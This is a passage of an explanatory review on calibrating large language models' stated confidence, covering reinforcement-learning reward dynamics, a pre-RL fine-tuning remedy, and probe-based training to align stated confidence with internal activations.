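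One obstacle is that models hardly ever state low confidence to begin with. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. If a model states confidence c_i with probability π_i, the slope of the average reward with respect to that number's logit is

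π_i × (u_i − J)

where u_i is the average reward for stating c_i and J is the average over all the numbers the model might state. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says "95%" in 99% of its replies and "30%" in the rest. Training pushes up "30%" only about a twenty-fifth as hard as it would if the model used the two numbers equally often.

As we would expect from this, when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier reward, its calibration error fell, but its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

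Their remedy is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Each reply's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the reply's score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, its right replies get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%, which average out to 40% across all its replies. The researchers then train on equal numbers of replies for each target, so the model learns to use the whole scale. The fine-tuning improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed about the same.

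*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes calibrating a differentiable readout instead of a stated number. Training could adjust this readout directly, without the model first having to generate a different number.

All these rewards depend on whether the answer is right, not on whether the stated number matches the model's internal state. They train calibration, which leads to honesty only if the model learns to base the number on its own best estimate. Xi and colleagues come closer to training honesty directly. They replaced the confidence stated in a model's own replies with the probe's reading of its activations, then fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited replies. For Qwen3-14B, this cut the ECE from 17.8% to 2.4% on TriviaQA and from 54.2% to 11.3% on other datasets.

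Even a faithful report of the internal state can be wrong. In one of the replies used for training, the model said with 85% confidence that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture, but the right answer is Glasgow. The probe's reading was 66%, so the new training text still expressed fairly high confidence in York.
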